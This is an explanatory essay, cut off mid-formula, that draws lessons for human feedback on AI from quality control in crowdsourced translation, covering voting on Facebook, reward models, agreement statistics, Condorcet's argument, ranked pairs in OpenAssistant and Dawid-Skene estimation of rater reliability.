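# Quality control in crowdsourced translation and its lessons for human feedback on AI

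## Crowdsourced translation and human feedback on AI

In crowdsourced translation, an organisation invites many people to translate a text, a website or a collection of videos piece by piece over the internet. Some volunteer, some earn a few cents a sentence, and most are not professional translators. Human feedback on AI consists of people's ratings, comparisons and corrections of an AI system's outputs, which developers use to train or evaluate the system. In both cases, the organisers need dependable results from contributors who vary in skill, care and honesty and whom they cannot supervise individually.

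Crowdsourced translation projects have worked on quality control since about 2008. They tried voting, reviewers, entrance tests and statistical weighting, and researchers compared some of the results with professional translations of the same text. Developers who collect opinions on a chatbot's answers seldom have a comparable reference, so the evidence from translation is useful to them.

### Three kinds of crowdsourced translation

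The best-known crowdsourced translation is done by volunteer communities. Facebook let its users translate its interface from January 2008, and Facebook (2008) reported that nearly 1,500 Spanish speakers had finished the Spanish version in less than four weeks, choosing wordings by vote. By the following year Facebook (2009) counted more than 65 languages. *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website*, the company's own account, mentions that contracted professionals and full-time language managers were also involved. TED, which publishes recorded talks, started with 200 volunteer subtitlers in 2009 and lists about 50,000 on its website. Volunteers also translate the menus and error messages of many open-source programs.

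Paid microtasks are small jobs that a researcher or company posts on an online marketplace, usually Amazon Mechanical Turk. For *Crowdsourcing Translation*, Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011) paid workers there $0.10 a sentence to translate 1,792 Urdu sentences into English. *Are Two Heads Better than One?* cites a project in which Mechanical Turk workers translated more than half a million words of Malayalam in under a week.

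In the remaining kind, ordinary users only rate machine translations. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could hover over a product title to see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, collected about 148,000 of these ratings for 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

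Chen (2022), in *An activity theory perspective on the TEP model replicated in translation crowdsourcing*, adopts a definition of translation crowdsourcing that excludes people who work strictly for money, while computational linguists routinely apply the term to paid workers. Chen also points out that crowdsourced translators usually receive single sentences or clauses, whereas TED gives one volunteer a whole talk and has a second person review it.

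### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people judge to be good, when nobody can write a formula for "good". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. RLHF starts with a model that has already learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word and can respond to a request.

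Developers first sample two or more answers from the model to the same prompt, such as a tenant's question about a rental contract. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.

Raters then judge the answers. They may score one answer by itself, say from 1 to 5, or make a preference comparison, choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, reports that nearly everyone trains on comparisons and keeps the scores as supplementary data. The form of the question varies. Anthropic's early interface had eight points between "A is much better" and "B is much better" and no option for a tie, while the public comparison site Arena allows ties. When several raters see the same pair, the developers also need a rule for combining their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes taking the majority choice from recording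 the percentage of raters on each side, which preserves the disagreement.

The comparisons serve to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal rewards, the formula gives 50%. It gives 73% if A's reward is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The model can then score answers that no human has read. This saves human work, but it also carries over the raters' biases. If they tended to pick the longer answer regardless of quality, the model will give longer answers higher scores.

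In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers can gather all their comparisons beforehand or keep collecting them as the model changes, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the offline and online versions. Direct preference optimisation, a popular related method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a reward model, so it depends just as much on good comparisons.

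### Who supplies human feedback today

Crowd workers still provide some of the human feedback on AI. Anthropic hires them through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

A great deal of money now goes to specialists. Recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a company that finds such people for AI developers, says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document cited in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026). About 91% of that came from companies that build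 AI models, and roughly two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the contractors. Many of these workers are not at the top of their professions. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists office professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a full-time job and a sideline, and new holders of advanced degrees who cannot find work.

The specialists' work has also changed. On one Mercor project that 凤凰网 describes, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a rubric, which is a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. An AI model can use a rubric to grade any number of answers during training. People still exercise judgment, but they do it by writing criteria before the answers to be graded are produced.

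Users are the remaining source of feedback. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asked them to choose one, and many products have a thumbs-up button. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data may include material from users' feedback and bug reports.

Models have taken over some of this work. The share varies by type of data, and nobody outside the companies can give an overall percentage. Lambert calls the collection of such data the most opaque part of the training that follows pre-training. According to Lambert, models now write most of the example answers that other models learn from, since few people can match them at scale except on the hardest problems. For preference comparisons, academic studies get similar results from AI and human judges, but the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models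 do much of the scoring, while people still create the tests and the correct answers. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to partly replace human judgments. In July 2026, Mercor bought a company that designs such environments.

Price explains much of the shift to AI feedback. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This seems to understate human bias a little, since people also share habits, and Lambert's own lecture warns about systematic biases in preference data. But much of what translation projects had to deal with can fairly be called noise, and they had several methods for handling it.

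### Redundancy, gold items and measures of agreement

Redundancy means collecting several answers or judgments for the same item. Suppose each rater picks the better of two translations 70% of the time, and the raters err independently. A majority vote of three raters is then right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. If the raters all make the same mistake, adding more of them doesn't help. Callison-Burch (2009), in *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, spent $10 on repeated judgments by Mechanical Turk workers and found that the combined judgments agreed well with those of experts.

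A gold item is a test item whose answer the organiser already knows. For example, five of the fifty comparisons in a batch might pair a correct translation with one that states the opposite of the source. A rater who gets three of those five wrong is probably not reading the translations. Zaidan and Callison-Burch had professional translations of every Urdu sentence and used a tenth of them to estimate how good each worker was.

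Often there are no known answers, and then the organiser can only ask how far raters agree with one another, or how far one rater agrees with himself or herself when an item comes round again. Raw percentages mislead here. Imagine two raters who each call 90 of 100 translations acceptable and who give the same verdict on 84. That sounds high, but two people handing out "acceptable" at random at that rate would agree on 82. Kappa corrects for this:

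kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, chance-corrected agreement is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had accepted only half of the translations, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 84 matching verdicts would give 0.68.

Kreutzer and colleagues asked three bilingual annotators to give star ratings to 1,000 of the eBay titles, and the annotators agreed little, with a kappa of 0.12. Three other annotators, who only had to agree or disagree with users' existing ratings, reached 0.45. The second task was easier, which probably explains some of the gap. The statistic may explain some of it too, since ordinary kappa treats four stars against five as just as large a disagreement as one star against five.

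Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. Suppose one rater gives four translations 1, 2, 4 and 5 stars and another gives them 2, 1, 5 and 4. The raters never give the same score, and kappa is −0.33. Alpha, with distances squared, is 0.83, because both raters give low scores to the same two translations and high scores to the other two. Alpha also works when raters have skipped some items.

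Published work on RLHF reports few agreement statistics. Most methods sections in the major papers had none, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026).

BLEU measures how close a translation is to one or more reference translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. It calculates the shares of the translation's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. If the reference is "the minister resigned on Monday after the vote", the good translation "the minister stepped down on Monday after the vote" scores 51, while the wrong translation "the minister resigned on Monday before the vote" scores 59. Such errors partly cancel out over many sentences and with several references, so BLEU is better suited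 to comparing whole sets of translations than to judging one sentence. Zaidan and Callison-Burch used it to compare whole sets. Before scoring the crowd's translations, they scored each of four professional translations of the Urdu set against the other three to learn what score a professional would get.

### Why the comparison is apt, and where it gives way

Most quality control for online piecework assumes a short list of possible labels, such as "cat" or "dog", that can be put to a vote. Translation has no such list. Four workers who translate the same Urdu sentence will produce four different English sentences, of which two may be fine, and the same is true of four answers to the tenant's question about the contract. The people who translate and those who give feedback on AI are also alike. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field,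 attributes the need for checks to workers whose skills and motives are unknown or very mixed.

Lambert holds that judging is far easier than producing, and the prices in the Urdu project seem to support this, at 10 cents for a translation and 2.5 cents for an edit. But every sentence needed several checks, so editing and ranking together cost $581.90, against $716.80 for all the translating. The checks also focused on the English. The editors were workers in the United States, recruited for their English, who polished the wording, and the rankers judged fluency. A person who doesn't know Urdu cannot see that a smooth sentence has the wrong meaning. That takes someone who could have translated it, and the industry standard that Chen describes accordingly requires a reviser to have all the translator's skills plus experience in the subject. Human feedback on AI also varies in the expertise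 it requires. Almost anyone can choose between two short poems, but a rater has to do much of a lawyer's work to find the mistake in a legal memorandum, and AI companies pay lawyers' rates for it.

The main difference is that two raters who disagree about a translation can reread the source text, while a preference may have no standard outside the rater to check it against. Coyne observes that simply asking which output someone likes better need not be a request for evidence about anything.

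## Choosing a translation by vote

Facebook settled differences between its volunteer translators by vote. Jiménez-Crespo's *From many one* describes the procedure as it stood in 2011. A short label such as "Upload photo" can illustrate the whole process.

Programmers extracted every translatable string, meaning every separate piece of interface text, from the English site and loaded the strings into an application that users could add to their profiles. The volunteers for each language began with a glossary of core terms, so that "photo" would have the same equivalent everywhere. They then moved on to the strings, some of which came with a note on where they appeared. Any volunteer could propose a wording. For "Upload photo", Spanish speakers might have offered "Subir foto", "Cargar foto" and "Subir una foto".

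The voting screen normally showed the English string, three candidate translations, and the total number of candidates. Each candidate had an up arrow and a down arrow beside it. Voters could not comment on this screen, but they could argue in a forum. They could also vote while using Facebook normally. *A Study into the Motivations of Internet Users Contributing to Translation Crowdsourcing* (Dombek, 2014) describes a mode that underlined any text on the page still open for translation or voting.

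Wong, Grimm and colleagues (2013) describe how to count the votes in *Community Translation on a Social Network*, a patent application for Facebook. Members can vote once on each candidate translation, but not on their own proposals. An up vote adds one point and a down vote subtracts one, although votes from members with a good record can count for more. Facebook may not have built everything in the application. The translations with the most votes went live, according to Adweek's *Tutorial*, and professionals checked them in the languages that Facebook fully supported.

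The method was fast. *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* reports that volunteers translated the site into Spanish and German in one week, and that a French draft was ready for review after 24 hours. The four weeks Facebook announced for Spanish in 2008 may include voting and checking. Over time, users produced more than four million phrases in over 90 languages, with several translations of a phrase in each language, according to Facebook's *names in translation and social language modeling*.

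Jiménez-Crespo reports that Facebook found voting worked for short strings but not for whole paragraphs or pages such as Help. MultiLingual's *Facebook* noted that Irish users could read the help text in only seven languages, at a time when articles credited the site with 65 to 80. The article does not establish whether the tool excluded help text or volunteers did not want to translate it, so the gap is weak evidence against voting.

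### What a majority adds

In the earlier example of redundancy, each rater independently picked the better of two translations 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A majority vote of five such voters is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right more than 99.9% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument in 1785, and it is the best reason for letting a crowd decide.

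It depends on two conditions. One is that voters are right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding voters makes the result worse. Voters can easily be wrong more often than right when they share a habit. Dombek reports that Polish volunteers complained to one another about translations with capitalised adjectives, which Polish uses only at the start of a sentence. If most voters have picked up the habit from English, adding voters will make the capitalised version more likely to win.

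The other condition is independence. Suppose Anna, Piotr and Ewa vote, but Piotr always copies Anna. The screen still shows three votes, but Anna and Piotr always form a majority, so Ewa's vote never matters. The result is right exactly when Anna is right, and accuracy falls back to 70%. If Piotr copies Anna half of the time and otherwise decides for himself, accuracy is 74.2%, again with three votes on the screen.

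### How votes came to depend on one another

*A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* reports that Facebook's dialog for translating a phrase on the page showed volunteers how others had voted on the existing translations. Wong and colleagues mention the option of showing a candidate's total only after the member has voted on it, which would have been an easy way to keep earlier votes from influencing later ones.

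A simple model illustrates how much damage visible vote counts could do. People vote one after another between two translations. Each person picks the right one with probability 0.7, unless one translation is already two votes ahead, in which case they vote for the leader. Consecutive voters can be treated as pairs. Both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise the score stays level and the next pair votes. The first pair to agree therefore decides the result, and the right translation wins with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. That is roughly as accurate as a majority vote of five independent voters, and further votes don't improve it because they only add to the lead.

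This affects how much weight a large vote total deserves. In *Enterprise Innovators*, Thicke interviewed Ghassan Haddad, who had directed Facebook's translation effort for five years. Haddad asked why he should replace a translation that had 150 positive votes with one that a single other person thinks is better. If those 150 people judged independently, he had a very good point. If most of them followed a visible lead, as in the model, the total might reflect the judgment of three or four people. Real voters are surely somewhere in between.

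An early start is an advantage even if nobody copies anyone else. Suppose a translation's score is its up votes minus its down votes. An older translation with 60 up votes and 40 down votes scores 20. A newer, better one that only 20 people have seen, with 18 up votes and 2 down votes, scores 16 and ranks lower. Comparing the share of up votes, 60% against 90%, would correct this, provided that enough people see the newer translation.

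A voting screen with three places may not show every candidate translation. In one discussion, which involved 106 people, Polish volunteers proposed 22 translations of "poke", the Facebook feature for nudging a friend. A ballot of three would have left out 19 of them. If the tool showed only the candidates with the most votes, a new translation could not have collected the votes it needed to appear, because voters would not have seen it.

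Volunteers also canvassed for votes. In May 2012 a member of the Polish translators' group posted a picture of a faulty string with the words "Let's vote!". Another replied that they had voted down every suggestion and would continue until Facebook learned the correct Polish for tagging someone in a photo. Somebody asked what vote result Facebook required to accept a new translation, so at least some voters did not know the voting rule. The group grew to only 71 members, while more than 5,000 Facebook users had the application set to Polish. Haddad likewise told Thicke that a handful of people did most of the translating in each language.

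Still, the Polish group was trying to correct a real mistake, and talking before a vote is not always harmful. Some of these volunteers consulted a language advice site run by a dictionary publisher and passed on what they had learned. Three people who discuss a string and agree on an answer that is right 85% of the time do better than three independent voters whose majority is right 78.4% of the time. Dependence between voters is harmful when they copy a guess. A group that wanted a wrong translation to win could also have canvassed in the same way.

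### Fixed labels and free text

People who agree that a message is spam all vote for the same label, but people who agree on what matters in a free-text answer may split their votes among different wordings.

*Join Our Community of Translators* (Lenihan, 2011) describes how Irish volunteers had this problem with "mobile phone". Some found "fón" in "fón póca" (literally "pocket phone") too English and preferred "guthán póca" or "guthán soghluaiste", which both use the official Irish word for a telephone. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters want "fón póca", 35 want "guthán póca" and 25 want "guthán soghluaiste", and that everyone in the last two groups prefers either "guthán" term to "fón póca". If each person has one vote, "fón póca" wins with 40, although the other 60 voters would have preferred either alternative.

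Facebook's arrows avoid this in principle, because the 60 can vote both "guthán" terms up and "fón póca" down. But if people only vote up their favourite, the totals are 40, 35 and 25 again. The tool warned volunteers who submitted a translation identical to an existing one, which kept exact duplicates from dividing the vote, but it didn't catch a version that differed by a comma. The Irish volunteers in fact chose "fón póca" at the glossary stage, and one of them later had to ask the others to stop submitting different terms.

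Some strings need more than one translation. "Posted a photo" is "opublikował zdjęcie" in Polish if a man did it and "opublikowała zdjęcie" if a woman did. A vote that picks only one form will be wrong for many users. For a time the Polish volunteers agreed on compromises such as "został(a)", with the feminine ending in brackets. Facebook eventually divided such strings into cases by gender or number and let volunteers translate and vote on each case separately.

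These problems get worse with longer texts. If a volunteer gets each sentence right 90% of the time, a five-sentence help paragraph will be free of mistakes only 59% of the time. And if there are two good ways to translate each sentence, there are 32 good paragraphs, of which voters will see perhaps three. They have to choose between paragraphs with different faults, when the best one would combine sentences from several of them. This is probably part of why voting failed for Facebook's help pages.

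Voters may also misunderstand the question. *Open Translation Tools*, a FLOSS Manuals handbook for people who build translation sites, warns that readers may think they are rating how interesting an article is instead of how well it was translated. It recommends stating the question in words next to the voting arrows. It also advises collecting votes on the same unit that people translate, such as a paragraph, and attaching each vote to a specific edit, so that a translation doesn't keep votes it earned before someone changed it.

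### How OpenAssistant merged rankings

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, had to pool opinions on free text from the beginning. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, answered them and judged each other's answers. The project counted votes for fixed labels, removing a message once several people had flagged it as spam, and used rankings to judge the quality of answers.

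A volunteer saw a conversation with two or more replies to the same message and dragged them into order. Under the guidelines, factual accuracy and helpfulness came first and length did not count. An admission of not knowing the answer belonged below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. Volunteers could also mark all the replies as factually wrong, an option that most preference comparisons lack.

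The project merged the rankings with a variant of "ranked pairs", a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many volunteers ranked each one above the other. It then goes through these results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted.

Suppose seven volunteers rank replies A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the majorities form a cycle. The ranked pairs method accepts the two stronger results and drops the weakest, which gives the final order A, B, C.

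The method deals well with vote splitting. If the Irish volunteers had ranked their three terms, both "guthán" terms would have beaten "fón póca" by 60 to 40, no matter how the 60 divided between them. Tideman wanted a method in which near-copies of a candidate would not spoil each other's chances.

OpenAssistant asked for only three rankings per reply, however, which limits what ranked pairs can do. When three people rank three replies and the majorities form a circle, every majority is 2 to 1. There is then no weakest result to drop, and the order depends on an arbitrary tie-break. The settings in the paper also allow at most two replies to a message, and with two replies ranked pairs is the same as an ordinary majority vote. The organisers changed their settings during the project, so this limit did not always apply.

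The volunteers ranked independently, which removes the problem of visible totals, but they were similar to one another. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A small number of very active people also did a large share of the work. Shared tastes among volunteers can correlate their votes almost as much as copying does, and no method of counting the votes will reveal this.

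OpenAssistant's vote also left out some candidates. The volunteers ranked replies that people had written, but the reward model then had to score replies written by a language model. Reinforcement learning raised one 30-billion-parameter model's rating in a contest between chatbots from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the difference between human-written and model-written replies partly explains these mixed results.

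### One judgment or several

Recent preference datasets vary widely in how many people judge each pair of answers. PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, has one participant per conversation, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). MultiPref has four judgments for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two from crowd workers and two from experts. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one dataset with three to five skilled raters per pair and another in which most pairs have a single rater. One judgment per pair seems to be the norm for training, since *ResponseRank* (2025) picks one of MultiPref's four at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

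Using a single judgment per comparison avoids copying and vote splitting, but it keeps the rater's full error rate and doesn't show which comparisons were close. This may be a sensible choice for training. The same 3,000 judgments can cover 3,000 comparisons with 70% of the labels right, or 1,000 comparisons with three judgments each and 78.4% right, and a reward model that learns from many similar comparisons does some of the averaging itself. Single judgments are poorly suited to testing, because a perfect model would agree with them only 70% of the time. *ResponseRank* accordingly tests its models on majority votes.

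An even number of raters creates ties. MultiPref's two experts disagree on 50.1% of the comparisons, so an expert "majority" depends on a tie-breaking rule for about half of the dataset. *Whose Gold?* tried several such rules. One that ranked the first answer above a tie and a tie above the second answer changed the results, but the reverse order did not. The paper attributes this to an imbalance in the data, since the second answer wins 1.78 times as often as the first. Two judgments per group are useful for measuring disagreement, but adding a third would better resolve it.

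Some developers keep only the items on which raters agree. For a test of emotion descriptions, *MER 2026* (2026) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs and kept the 380 with a consensus. For comparison, three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would all agree on 37% of two-way choices, and their shared answer would be right in 93% of those cases. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on judging images, collected 9 to 19 judgments per pair for most of its sources and trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement was above 95%.

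This kind of filtering removes a lot of noise, but it can't remove a mistake that all the raters share, because they agree on it. It also discards most pairs of nearly equal quality, so a reward model trained on the remaining data sees few of them, and a test made from that data is easier than the choices people actually face.

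## Weighting contributors by their estimated reliability

A majority vote gives careful and careless translators the same influence. In Facebook's patent application, Wong and colleagues instead propose multiplying each up or down vote by a weight, which they call the voter's credibility coefficient. The weight depends on how other members voted on the voter's earlier translations, so people whose own translations are popular have more influence over everyone else's.

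Suppose two members, each with a weight of 0.5, vote for a translation and one member with a weight of 2 votes against it. (These weights are invented, since the application gives no formula for them.) The score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, although more members voted for the translation than against it. Votes from a reader's friends can also count for more than votes from strangers, or be the only ones that count, so two people might see different translations of the same phrase.

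The application also describes a controversy index. A translation with 100 up votes and 98 down votes has the same unweighted score as one with two up votes and no down votes, but it divides voters almost evenly, so it would get a high index. The system could then prefer a less disputed translation. A project with expert reviewers could also use such an index to decide which translations they should review first.

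The application introduces many of its features with "in one embodiment", and it is not evidence that Facebook weighted anyone's vote. It also doesn't report a test of the idea. Good translators are probably good judges of translations too, but a weight based on members' own translations can't be calculated for those who vote often and never translate.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

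A more direct approach is to assess voters by their votes. This looks circular, because finding out who is reliable takes the right answers, and finding the right answers takes knowing who is reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out a way round the problem for medical records, where the true answer about a patient may not be available. The procedure has four steps:

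1. Guess the answer to every item. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes majority vote as the usual first guess.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out how often each person made each kind of error.
3. Use these error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for every item.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

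Step 3 is where a minority can win. Marta picks the better of two translations 90% of the time, while Jan and Olga each do so 60% of the time. Before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Marta votes for A, and Jan and Olga vote for B. If A is better, Marta is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, the probability of the same votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore

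0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

A majority vote would have chosen B. Each vote multiplies the odds for the voter's choice by the voter's chance of being right divided by their chance of being wrong, which is 9 for Marta and 1.5 for each of the others. It would take six people like Jan to outvote her. A vote from someone who is right half the time doesn't change the odds, and one from someone who is right only 40% of the time is evidence for the other translation.

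Repeating the calculation matters because the first estimates are poor. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". If the three judge thousands of pairs and the organiser starts with majority votes, Marta appears to be right 82% of the time and the others 76%, since Jan and Olga can outvote her when she is right. These figures give Marta a 31% chance of being right when the other two disagree with her. That estimate passes 50% on the sixth recalculation and eventually settles at the correct 80%.

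The information comes from how often contributors agree. Marta agrees with Jan on 58% of the pairs and with Olga on 58%, but Jan and Olga agree with each other on only 52%. If the three make their errors independently, accuracies of 90% for Marta and 60% for Jan and Olga explain these figures exactly. Accuracies of 10% for Marta and 40% for the other two explain them equally well, because the three would agree just as often if they all reversed every answer. The votes alone cannot distinguish these two possibilities. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*, therefore list two conditions for combining answers: most of the crowd must be reliable, and every question needs enough answers.

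The full method keeps a separate error rate for each true answer, which captures differences that a single accuracy figure would hide. For example, a reviewer might accept 95% of good translations and 70% of bad ones. An acceptance from this reviewer multiplies the odds that a translation is good by only about 1.4, but a rejection multiplies the odds that it is bad by 6.

*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) measured how well such estimates match workers' real error rates. With three workers and 400 tasks, the estimates from repeated recalculation were off by 0.035 on average, while those from comparing each worker with the majority were off by 0.062.

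Simpler weights may achieve very little. If each person's vote counted in proportion to their accuracy, Jan and Olga would have 1.2 together against Marta's 0.9, so she would still lose. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve raters, two of them adversarial, with five judgments per item. Majority vote recovered 87.3% of the correct labels, a simple reliability-weighted vote 88.1%, and Dawid and Skene's method 94.4%. When the simulation replaced the two adversaries with mediocre raters and used three judgments per item, majority vote and the simple weights both scored 85.4%, against 88.7% for Dawid and Skene's method.

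Collecting more judgments per item can work as well as weighting contributors. In the simulations in *STABLEVAL* (2026), majority vote got much worse when some raters were adversarial, but all the methods gave similar results once there were many judgments per item. Adding more items, however, does not always help. Dawid and Skene's method sorts items into classes, and *AGORA* (2026) proves for panels of AI judges that if quality is continuous, part of the method's error remains however large the dataset is.

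### Picking the best of fourteen translations

Dawid and Skene's method needs a short list of possible answers, and translation does not have one. Zaidan and Callison-Burch therefore scored each translation in their Urdu project using evidence about the text and the translator.

They first bought one translation of each sentence. The quality was noticeably low, most likely because workers had pasted the Urdu into automatic translation systems. For the second round, they turned the Urdu text into images so that workers couldn't paste it, and bought three more translations per sentence. Other workers then produced ten edited versions of each sentence, bringing the total to fourteen candidates. Five workers ranked the four unedited translations. 52 people translated, 320 edited and 245 ranked.

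A candidate's score was a weighted sum of 21 features. Six described the sentence itself, including how closely its word sequences matched English on the web, whether its length was plausible, and how much it differed from the other translations. Twelve described the worker, including their average on each sentence feature, their native language, how many years they had spoken Urdu and English, and whether they were in India or Pakistan. The last three came from the rankings. An additional calibration feature was the BLEU score of the worker's translations against professional ones on about 10% of the data. The same professional translations were also used to set the weights.

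| How the translation was chosen | BLEU |
|---|---|
| A machine translation system, for comparison | 26.91 |
| Average worker, no selection | 28.13 |
| Most similar to the other translations (consensus) | 34.41 |
| Sentence features | 34.95 |
| Worker features | 35.79 |
| Best average rank | 36.64 |
| Ranking features | 37.14 |
| Calibration alone | 37.82 |
| All features | 39.06 |
| Professional translators | 42.38 |

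Using all the features closed about three quarters of the gap between the average worker and the professionals. Calibration, which uses how well a person translated a small part of the text, closed two thirds by itself and was more useful than any other group of features. The comparison slightly favors calibration because the consensus and best-rank methods chose among the four unedited translations, while the feature-based methods could also choose edited ones. Restricted to the unedited translations, calibration scored 37.22, still a little above the best-rank method.

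Zaidan and Callison-Burch also calculated the scores that perfect selection could achieve. Always taking the sentence from whichever of the four workers had the best overall record would have scored 40.64. Always taking the best sentence would have scored 43.75, higher than the professionals. So most of the possible improvement came from choosing the right person, but even the best workers sometimes wrote a worse sentence than another worker did.

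Setting the weights from the workers' rankings instead of professional translations lowered the score to 34.86, which is worse than taking the translation with the best average rank. But using all the features required fewer professional translations than calibration alone, which would have needed them for 30% to 40% of the data to match what all the features achieved with 10%.

The workers cost under $1,500, including Amazon's fee, and professional translations of a tenth of the sentences would have added roughly $1,000. Later work on the same data puts professional translation at about $6 a sentence, or $10,750 for the whole set, so the crowdsourced version cost a little under a quarter as much. The paper's figure of more than a tenfold saving fits a comparison with all four professional translations in the dataset, but most customers need only one. Using the workers' rankings to choose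 which translation to edit could also make editing cheaper. The score was still 38.67 with ranking done first, and the paper recommends that order.

BLEU is a rather weak basis for calling the result nearly professional. The paper tuned its weights to raise BLEU and then used BLEU to measure success, and nobody who read Urdu checked the selected sentences for meaning. In the paper's own results, the machine translation system scored only 1.22 BLEU points below the average worker, yet its output was almost useless as a reference for ranking six other translation systems. Its correlation score on that test was 0.08, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 for the average worker, 0.77 for the selected translations and 0.81 for the professional ones. The selected translations did well on this second test too, which is better evidence than their BLEU score alone.

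### Finding the good translators early

Paying for four translations and discarding three is wasteful if the same people always produce the best one. In *Cost Optimization for Crowdsourcing Translation*, Gao, Xu and Callison-Burch (2015) went back to the Urdu data and found that workers' quality was surprisingly steady over time, with good translators continuing to do well and bad ones rarely producing a good translation.

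They then tested how soon an organiser could tell the two apart. They ranked workers by how well their first few sentences scored against professional translations, then compared this ranking with one based on all their work. The correlation, weighted by how much each worker had translated, was 0.21 after one sentence, 0.70 after five, 0.81 after ten and 0.94 after twenty. Another forty sentences raised it only to 0.98.

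Estimating workers' reliability allows an organiser to stop hiring most of them. With only the top quarter of workers, as ranked by a statistical model, the selected translations scored 38.53 and each sentence needed 1.95 translations on average. Keeping everyone required four translations per sentence and did not improve the score, which was 38.37.

Gao and colleagues also tried buying translations one at a time. A model scored each translation as it arrived, and they stopped buying once a score passed a threshold. With the threshold set to preserve 95% of the best achievable BLEU score, they bought 2.21 translations per sentence and reached a BLEU score of 38.05, compared with 38.99 for their version of the original method.

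Both approaches roughly halve the payments to non-professional translators. The total bill falls by less, because the professional translations used for calibration cost as much as before. This fixed cost matters for 1,792 sentences, but hardly at all for the millions needed to train a translation system. A live project may also save less than this reanalysis suggests, because it would have to persuade the best quarter of its workers to do everyone else's work. The reanalysis left out sentences that none of the retained workers had translated.

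An early trial could also be used for human feedback on AI, but twenty items would be too few for preference comparisons. A comparison with a known answer can only be marked right or wrong, so it gives less information about a rater than a translated sentence scored on a fine scale. A rater who gets 14 out of 20 right may have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Narrowing this range to five percentage points either way takes more than 300 comparisons.

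### Reliability terms in reward models

The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for the person who is judging. If A's reward is two points above B's, everybody is supposed to choose A with a probability of 88%. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a version with a reliability term β for each rater s:

P(s prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β_s(r(A) − r(B)))

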